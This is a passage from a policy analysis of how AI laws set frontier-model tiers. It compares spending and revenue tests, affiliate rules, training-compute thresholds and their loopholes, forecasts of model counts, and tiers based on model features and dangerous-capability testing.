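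The narrower measure would miss a developer whose advantage came mostly from expensive researchers or data. It could wrongly cover a business that spends heavily on running other companies' models for its customers, unless the law excluded that spending, which would be hard where the same chips train models at night and serve customers during the day. A company that rents chips could also cross the threshold before one that designs its own, because it may pay much more for the same number of operations.

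### How the FRONTIER Act counts spending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, puts the idea into a bill. It keeps the part of their June draft on frontier AI and adds a spending test. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service; the definitions discussed here come from the July bill.

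The bill counts "AI-related development expenditures", meaning amounts paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. A frontier developer is "large" if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion of this spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. The developer must recalculate its totals on the first day of every month.

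The spending counts regardless of how the company's accountants treat it. Businesses usually spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so a developer that buys $900 million of chips for training and expects them to last five years might report a cost of $180 million a year. A test based on reported annual expenses would count only that $180 million, whereas the bill appears to count the full $900 million once the company has paid it or become liable for it.

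The drawback is that no company already publishes the figure the bill uses, which is spending on AI development. Ordinary accounts show revenue, and listed US companies report research and development costs, but neither figure isolates that spending. Somebody has to decide how much of the cost of a data centre, or of an engineer's salary, counts as developing AI and how much as serving customers. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to assign more to serving customers. The government could require an auditor to certify the split, but auditors would first need agreed rules for making it.

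The definition is also broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it doesn't require the AI to be general or advanced. Suppose a carmaker spends $1.2 billion on driving software and then trains one language model just large enough to make it a frontier developer. Its spending on driving software would count, so the carmaker would become a large frontier developer even if the language model was a minor project. Bommasani's second objection therefore still applies, but only to firms that have crossed the compute threshold.

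Counting security and evaluation costs also means that safety work can move a developer into the upper tier. A developer that has spent $995 million would enter it by hiring a team of testers for $10 million. Few companies would cancel safety work for this reason alone, and excluding those costs would encourage companies to relabel ordinary research as safety research, so the drafters were probably right to count them.

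Because the total covers 36 months, the "large" threshold averages out at about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The long window also makes the law less likely to stop covering a developer that gets into trouble. If a laboratory spent $100 million a month for one year and then nothing, its total would stay at $1 billion or more for over two years after the spending stopped. It would remain in the upper tier for that time, provided its revenue over each window was high enough.

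### A laboratory with $2 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's higher tiers as "keyed to" AI-related development expenditures, but a developer also has to pass the revenue test.

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model above the compute threshold and has no affiliates. It spent $300 million on AI development in its first calendar year, $600 million in its second and $1.1 billion in its third, for a total of $2 billion. It earned nothing in the first year, $10 million in the second and $30 million in the third, for a total of $40 million. The table shows its position at the start of the fourth year.

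| Rule | Company test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, upper tier | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Not large, with $30 million |
| June 2026 discussion draft, lower tier | More than $50 million in revenue in the preceding year | Not even a frontier developer |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Not large: it spent twice the required amount but earned $10 million too little |
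| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | More than $1 billion in AI spending last year, or planned for this year | Covered, with $1.1 billion last year |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Canary Institute's follow-up post, credits the July bill with fixing the gap that Safe Superintelligence illustrated. The bill fixed it only for the lowest tier, which has no revenue test, so the invented laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The gap remains in the tier above, where a laboratory could spend $20 billion and still not count as large if it sold almost nothing.

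The revenue test seems to add little. Every company it removes from the tier has spent at least $1 billion, so it doesn't protect companies too poor to comply. It may also encourage a laboratory to keep its best model for internal use, where the public would learn less about it, instead of selling access. Requiring a developer to meet either test instead of both would make the tier too broad, because a frontier developer with $51 million in revenue would count as large however little it spent. It would be simpler to delete the revenue test from the "large" tier and keep only the spending test.

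### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

Any company-wide threshold gives developers an incentive to split into several companies that each fall below it. A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could put its training runs, data collection and model testing into three firms that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as a serious objection, although their sample wording mentions only an individual or entity and does not add up spending across a group of companies.

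SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both deal with this through an affiliate rule, which adds related companies' figures together. In SB 53, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The three firms above would count as one.

The July bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but adding the words "directly or indirectly", as California did, would remove the doubt.

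Even a well-drafted affiliate rule depends on what "control" means. Under US banking law, a company controls a bank if it owns at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares, can choose most of its directors or, in the Federal Reserve's judgement, has a controlling influence over it. The third test exists because investors can gain influence without owning the shares. An AI laboratory might depend on one investor for most of its money and all of its chips even though that investor had no votes. Under a rule limited to majority ownership, the two would not count as affiliates.

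Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other legal tools for dealing with artificial divisions. Veil piercing lets a court disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually after the owners have abused it. In bankruptcy, substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of related companies. Under labour law's "integrated enterprise" test, nominally separate employers can count as one if they share, for example, management, ownership and control over staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these tools to work better for AI than elsewhere, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier and an attempt at evasion would therefore be obvious.

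They are probably right that regulators would notice, but proving the case takes longer. Courts pierce the corporate veil reluctantly and after something has gone wrong, so the doctrine is a poor way to decide who must file a safety report next month. A common-control test written into the law settles the question in advance, and a regulator can keep the other doctrines for unusual cases.

Some companies that develop a model together have no common controller. Four independent companies might set up a joint venture that none of them controls, and each pay suppliers $300 million directly towards training a shared model. Their combined spending would be $1.2 billion, but no company's total would reach $1 billion, and the joint venture itself would spend almost nothing. To cover such cases, a drafter could count any money that others spend on a developer's models as the developer's spending.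 Ordinary outsourcing is less of a problem because a developer's payments to a contractor still count as spending.

The affiliate rule can also cover too much. Suppose a holding company owns both the invented laboratory and a chain of hotels that took in $20 million over the same three years. The combined revenue would be $60 million, and the laboratory would count as large because of the hotels. Combining AI spending across a group makes more sense, since that money was spent on the activity the law regulates.

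### How firms respond to size thresholds in other fields

Companies limit their size to stay below regulatory thresholds, and economists have measured how much. The best-known study concerns French labour law, which imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, including setting up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. It compared the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth distribution that an economic model predicted without the rule. More firms than predicted had just under 50 employees, and fewer had slightly more.

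They estimated from the size of that distortion that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on the French labour market and can't be assumed to apply to an AI law.

Some firms that seemed to stop growing just below the threshold may instead have miscounted or under-reported their staff. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, economists who studied the same thresholds for the French statistics office in 2010, found a much smaller drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in payroll declarations than in firms' tax returns. Misreporting is a different problem for a regulator, and better auditing can reduce it.

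US banks are a closer comparison, because they are larger and employ people to study the rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with $10 billion in assets and further ones at $50 billion, a threshold Congress later raised. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) compared banks near the two thresholds with other banks, before and after the Act. They found that banks just below a threshold slowed their asset growth once the Act was in place.

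In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used the bunching of banks below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost, reasoning that a bank will give up growth only if doing so costs it no more than complying would. The estimated costs were substantial but well below the banks' own estimates. Legislators have reason to expect a similar gap when AI companies tell them how burdensome a proposed tier would be.

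### What this evidence implies for AI companies

The reasoning behind these studies applies to AI better than their numbers do. A company gains from staying below a threshold only if the duties would cost more than the profit it gives up. Suppose SB 53's extra duties cost a developer $10 million a year, and each additional dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. The developer would give up at most $50 million in revenue to avoid the duties, so only a company whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $550 million might hold back. The range is probably narrower in practice, because investors in AI companies tend to value growth more than current profit.

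Spending thresholds work slightly differently, because a developer that spends less to stay below one saves money but gives up whatever it would have built with it. A laboratory that plans to spend $1.4 billion in a competitive year is unlikely to cut its budget by $400 million to avoid filing some reports. One that plans to spend $1.02 billion might postpone a chip order from December to January. Under a calendar-year test, that delay could keep it out of the upper tier for another year. Under the FRONTIER Act's rolling total, it would generally postpone the new status by only about a month.

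Heavier duties would give developers more reason to restructure to avoid the upper tier. If that tier required a licensing process that could delay a model's release by six months, avoiding it might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to justify the cost of an elaborate corporate structure. A legislature that attaches strict duties to a size threshold therefore needs a stronger affiliate rule than one that requires only published reports.

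The largest difference is the number of firms. France has thousands of firms with around 50 employees, so economists can see a bulge in the distribution of firm sizes even though they cannot tell which firms deliberately stayed small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the US, which is too few for such a bulge to show, so a regulator would have to examine each company's contracts and accounts. A single successful evasion would also matter far more. A French manufacturer that stops at 49 employees leaves one workplace without a works council, whereas one AI laboratory just below the threshold could be a sizeable part of the industry the law was written for.

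## Tiers based on the computing power or money used in training

A threshold based on the resources used to train a model avoids some of the problems of measuring company size. A model falls into the same tier whether a startup without revenue or a large technology group trains it. A company also can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because the resources are counted per model. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the measure. New York and California both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

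### How to estimate training compute

A developer does not have to log every operation. Language models learn from text divided into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

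training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database of AI models. That is nearly four times the EU threshold, but Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the American one.

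Small models are far below both thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe several unnamed models as examples. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second model has six times as many parameters but took less compute to train, so a threshold based on model size alone would rank the two differently.

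The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers should count only the active ones.

Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. A company running 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 117.

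Compute thresholds need a definition of "operation". Chips often multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI counts this as two operations, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which publishes Epoch AI's figures. A developer that counted it as one would report 8 × 10^25 for a model that Epoch AI would put at 1.6 × 10^26, and would appear to be below California's threshold. SB 53's definitions do not specify which count to use. Chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, so that each operation requires fewer resources. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

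### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues for this measure, and Toner and Fist give similar reasons in their summary of workshops on frontier AI held by two US think tanks. For a given type of model, more training compute usually brings more ability, so new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Those runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers without a separate rule about company size.

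Developers can also estimate compute in advance, and the Commission expects them to do so before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not exist yet. If it is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total, because further training, even after release, could push the model over the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

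The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.04 × 10^25. This margin could decide whether some real models are counted as above the EU threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, six of them with estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

Data centre operators can check part of the figure. Frontier developers mostly train on large, tightly connected groups of advanced chips, which only a few companies run. Toner and Fist suggest that these companies could be required to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute and ask them to declare what they plan to do with it. An operator's records would show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the compute used.

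But those records might not show how the customer divided the time between several models, or between training and serving users. A developer with its own data centres would be checking itself. Toner and Fist also warn that strict duties on operators could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder for a regulator to monitor.

### What to include in the total

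Training a modern model involves much more than one long run. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Sometimes a separate "reward model" does the scoring. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is artificial examples for training other models. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model.

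The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. California's statute has a shorter definition, which leaves it unclear whether several of these activities count.

| Compute spent on | European Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own later fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule, except for training a separate reward model | Included |
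| Generating synthetic data | Included if the data are private, even for samples the developer throws away; excluded if the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if people learned from them but nothing went into the model | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model for dangers | Excluded | Not mentioned |

These choices can determine a model's tier. Suppose a laboratory uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run, 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. It also used 3 × 10^24 on an earlier run that it abandoned. The total under the Commission's rules is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. Leaving out the synthetic data would lower the total to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, while adding the abandoned run would raise it to 1.35 × 10^25.

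Because of the exclusion for public data, this laboratory could publish its synthetic data, apparently subtract the compute used to make them, and so fall below the threshold. The Commission excluded public data because developers may be unable to tell which public text came from a model. That is a good reason to excuse a developer that finds such data online, but a weaker reason to excuse the company that generated them.

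Excluding abandoned runs makes sense if compute is a proxy for ability, because a discarded model adds nothing to the finished one. But if the laboratory starts its next run from the abandoned model's weights, it must include the compute that produced them, so it cannot present one long run as several short ones. Toner and Fist expected this kind of behaviour. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, they point out, and many people have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

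Excluding testing also avoids a problem with the FRONTIER Act's spending measure, under which hiring safety testers can move a developer into a higher tier.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies download an open-weight model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the further training used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies a large model therefore faces a lower threshold if the developer keeps the compute secret and the company cannot estimate it.

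The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. With a fixed number, a company that modified a large model could have different duties from one that made the same change to a small model. The Commission acknowledged that, at the time, few modifications were likely to reach a third.

The one-third cutoff can leave nobody with the duties that normally come with a model above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The second company would apparently not count as the provider, because it used slightly less than a third of the original amount, and the first company did not carry out the extra training.

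SB 53 has no such fraction. It counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Someone who slightly modifies a downloaded frontier model has used very little, so a court would probably not treat them as a frontier developer. The outcome is less clear if a company adds 7 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, because the modified model's total would be above 10^26 but neither Meta nor the other company would have used that much.

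### Measuring the cost in dollars

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill valued the computing at average cloud prices when training started, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. This meant a developer that owned its chips could not claim a lower cost than one that rented them. Researchers' salaries and payments for data did not count toward the $100 million.

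Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so the two tests initially covered nearly the same models. That overlap would have shrunk as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $75 million and would no longer fall under the bill, although it would be just as capable.

A threshold based on the cost of training is useful for sparing developers with small budgets, because it limits the tier to expensive projects. But it can miss dangerous abilities as they become cheaper to develop and more common. Cloud prices also rise and fall with demand, so two companies that train identical models six months apart could fall on different sides of the threshold.

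In his veto message, Governor Newsom said the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. Adding a cost test to a compute test does little to address his point, since both measure the resources used to train the model.

### Getting the same ability with less training compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds because many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that a developer could use to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding a small model, and using more compute for each answer. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, which address some of their concerns.

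It was unclear whether a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, counted fine-tuning, and this left a loophole. The EU and California now count it. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to count fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They based the figure on published scaling laws, which relate a model's compute to its error in predicting text. Under those laws, reducing the error by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance, takes about 14.4% more compute. They wanted to exclude smaller adjustments because these are so common. In December 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

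A cutoff can miss a small amount of training that greatly improves a model. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that can drastically improve a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its original training compute. The cumulative rules in the EU and California would not reliably catch this either. For example, a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that became much more capable after 1% more training would still be below the EU threshold.

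Distillation is a more serious problem. A developer could train a powerful teacher model, keep it private, and sell only a student model that used much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. This estimate is rough because it comes partly from comparisons of model size and from experiments on other questions. In one direct comparison they report, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Even that reduction would bring a model's training compute down from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 operations.

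The Commission has left this loophole partly open. The student's total includes the compute the teacher used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. SB 53 handles unreleased teachers better in one respect, since training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer even if it doesn't release the model. But a student trained with less compute than that is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it.

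Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every model distilled from one above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option would also cover a small model that had learned only to summarise emails. The second would leave out the smallest distilled models, but the computing power saved by distillation varies so much between methods that a single factor would often be wrong.

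Developers can also build a large model by adding parameters to a smaller trained one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the training compute. The Commission's guidelines now require developers to count the compute used to train any weights they reuse, but developers still benefit from whatever compute the method saves.

The last technique is to use more compute when the model answers. A model can generate many possible solutions and choose the best, or reason at length before replying. In one coding test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, using a thousand times more compute per answer helped as much as using over a hundred times more in training. This could matter for the law, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed in 2024. Epoch AI thinks this small reasoning model was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

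Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra compute per answer into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the normal amount for each answer would count as if it had been trained with about 10^26. This would be hard to apply because customers can often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could move between tiers with each request. Developers could also no longer work out their tier before training. Pistillo and Villalobos note that long reasoning makes every answer more expensive, which limits how widely developers would use it just to avoid a law.

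### How closely compute tracks ability and risk

When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the figure from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

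An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a model at 10^23 with one at 10^25, but it makes compute a poor guide for models near a threshold. Epoch AI also made the comparison easier by leaving out reasoning models and using only reference models that were about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. The match is likely to be worse across models of different ages and designs.

Benchmark scores measure only ability. In 2023, Bommasani knew of no demonstration that compute reliably predicted the results of risk tests, let alone a model's effects on society. Training compute is also the same whether a developer keeps the model in a laboratory or offers it to a hundred million people.

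The relationship is weakest between different kinds of model. Bommasani noted that image generators used less training compute than language models, and this was still true in mid-2025, when Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, used less than 10^23. People had used an earlier version to make pornographic images, but a threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover many harmless language models. Video generators need far more compute, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25. It found no publicly disclosed biology model at that scale.

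Drafters can partly correct for this with separate thresholds. The revoked US executive order used 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. The Commission also considers what a model produces. As a rough guide, it treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally fall outside the rules.

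### Algorithmic progress and the models of 2026

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If this compute fell threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when a law passed would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then, a model with that ability could fall below both the American and the EU thresholds.

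A single annual rate of improvement is a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An improvement that gives a frontier laboratory a threefold gain may therefore give a university with few chips a much smaller one. This should slow the spread of dangerous abilities to small developers somewhat, but it does not help a regulator whose threshold is too high to cover the frontier laboratories.

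Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws based on compute could soon become ineffective. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and he thought they might run short of good training text. If further progress came from reasoning instead of larger training runs, a compute threshold might miss the source of that progress.

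Training runs have nevertheless continued to grow. Epoch AI estimates that training used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, and about 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Our World in Data, the GPT-6 Astra figure is the highest in Epoch AI's database, and training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

But Caputo was right that a very large training run would not always be necessary. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's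 Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the training that follows the main run. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the American threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to identify every frontier model. Even if a larger model makes Anthropic a frontier developer, SB 53 would not require transparency reports for capable Claude models below the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

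Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, although Anthropic's revenue makes the extra paperwork easier to afford than it would be for most companies.

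### How many models exceed each threshold

A threshold can also cover too many models as large training runs become routine. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how quickly this would happen. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used trends in investment, hardware and the number of notable models.

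| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Public models in April 2025, as cited by Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 | – | About 30, or 10 to 80 depending on the scenario |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 | 165, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 | 81, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | – | 235, or 61 to 528 depending on the scenario |

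The number of cases a regulator would handle could differ from these numbers. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that some of the models may be available only in China and that the EU might also regulate companies that modify a model. Epoch AI counts all the versions that developers build on one large training run as a single model, while a law may treat some of them separately.

So far, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations seems to be growing more slowly than in Epoch AI's main forecast. Thomas reported a handful in July 2026, which is closer to the scenario with ten models, in which investment levels off. Investment has not levelled off, so growth may be slower because companies such as Anthropic have found cheaper ways to improve their models.

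Some models may also be missing from the count. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic's disclosure was unusual, as most large laboratories keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Regulators can require developers to report them, but independent researchers mostly have to guess whether a threshold still works.

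Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 9.4 × 10^25, close to the American one. It would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models too.

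### Compute as a first filter

Few people who study compute thresholds want regulators to rely on them alone. Pistillo and Villalobos describe them as a way to preselect models that may be dangerous. Toner and Fist think the thresholds could be useful in a legal definition but are unlikely to be enough over the longer term. On this view, a regulator uses compute to choose which models to look at first, then examines those models more closely to decide what their developers must do.

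A threshold based on training compute or spending works well for models that turn out to be harmless, provided the duties it triggers are light. If developers only have to notify a regulator and run some tests, covering a harmless model by mistake puts little burden on them. The EU also lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute. Light duties give developers less reason to use the loopholes.

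Missing a model is a much more serious error for a filter than catching one unnecessarily, since nobody examines the missed models afterwards. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would probably catch many of the capable models that are now missed. In mid-2025, it would have raised the number of models above the threshold on Epoch AI's list from 2 to 33, which a specialised agency could reasonably handle. It would still miss image generators, many distilled models and most models for biology, and no practical threshold for language models would catch them all.

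There is therefore a good case for using compute as a first filter for large general-purpose models, if the threshold is low and the first duties are light. A regulator could probably read notifications for the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It would struggle to audit them all in depth, and it could not decide which to audit first from compute alone.

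## Tiers based on the model's features and test results

Training compute measures the resources that went into a model, so it can only suggest what the model can do. Lawmakers can also base tiers on the model itself. Some features are visible without testing, such as whether the model produces text or images, how many parameters it has, and whether the public can download it. But somebody has to test the model to learn whether it can help someone break into a bank or grow a dangerous virus.

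### Modality, generality and size

Modality gives drafters some idea of what harm to expect. A duty to label artificial pictures suits an image generator, and a duty to screen for toxins suits a biology model such as ESM-2, whose inputs and outputs are protein sequences. But modality does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones of the same kind. A model that writes birthday poems and one that finds flaws in banking software may both take in and produce text. Modality also works badly for the largest models, which handle many kinds of data. Bommasani and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 2.0 accepted text, code, images, audio and video. A law with one tier for each modality would have placed it in nearly every tier.

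Drafters use generality to exclude narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays, from a frontier law. It works well for that, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a specialised model for designing viruses could do more damage than a chatbot that handles a hundred kinds of office work. Generality is also hard to measure, because the number of tasks a model can do depends on how finely someone divides them.

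The number of parameters is easier to establish. The developer chooses it before training, and anyone with the weights can count them, although outsiders have to trust the developer of a closed model. But a model with 600 billion parameters might use only 40 billion for each token, so the law would have to specify which figure counts. Developers can also prune a model by deleting parameters that contribute little. Maldonado's essay for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists pruning among several ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour. EU regulators may consider the parameter count when they decide whether a model poses systemic risk, but only alongside other evidence, and the count doesn't justify much more weight than that.

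### Open and closed weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies, but independent researchers can then study the model closely, and companies that build on it depend less on the developer for information. Openness is therefore a better reason to change which duties apply than to move a model up or down a tier.

The EU AI Act mostly takes this approach. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act lifts both duties for a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights do not reveal what that data was. A licence that forbids commercial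 use does not qualify, according to the Commission's guidelines.

These exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The EU's legislators explained in the Act's preamble that transparency is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the rules. They eased the duties because publishing a model's design makes some paperwork redundant, but publishing it doesn't test the model for dangerous abilities or protect anyone from them. The legislators also warned in the preamble that compliance measures may be harder to carry out once an open model is public.

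That timing problem limits how useful openness is as a trigger for stricter duties. A developer can publish a closed model's weights in an afternoon, and a thief can publish them without the developer's consent. If the duties began only when the weights became public, they would begin too late to prevent the release. A drafter who wants extra testing for open-weight models should require it once the developer plans to publish the weights.

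### How a tier based on test results would work

None of these features shows what a model can do, so a legislature concerned about a particular danger may prefer to test for it. For example, it could test whether models could help criminals break into hospital computers, and apply stricter duties to those that could.

The drafter must first define the dangerous ability. "Finding flaws in software" is too broad, because people who protect hospital computer systems also do this. "Taking control of a fully updated server, without human help, through a flaw that nobody has disclosed" is narrow enough to test, although it would miss a model that could not do this but was very good at tricking staff into revealing passwords.

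The next step is to choose a test. Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run, but they measure knowledge more than practical skill. Testers could instead give the model practical tasks, ask experts to probe it, or compare how people perform with and without its help. For the hospital law, practical tasks seem best. They would use 40 isolated copies of real servers, each with a flaw that is not public.

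The law must then specify how hard testers have to try to bring out the ability, which specialists call elicitation. Testers could ask the model once, in plain words. They could also give it hacking tools, let it reason for hours, retrain it not to refuse, or let it try again after each failure. The amount of effort can affect the result more than the choice of test. If the model has a 20% chance of breaking into any given server on each attempt, one attempt per server will get it into about 8 of the 40 servers. With ten independent attempts per server, its chance of getting into each one rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and it will break into about 36. A sensible rule would set the effort at roughly what a plausible attacker could manage.

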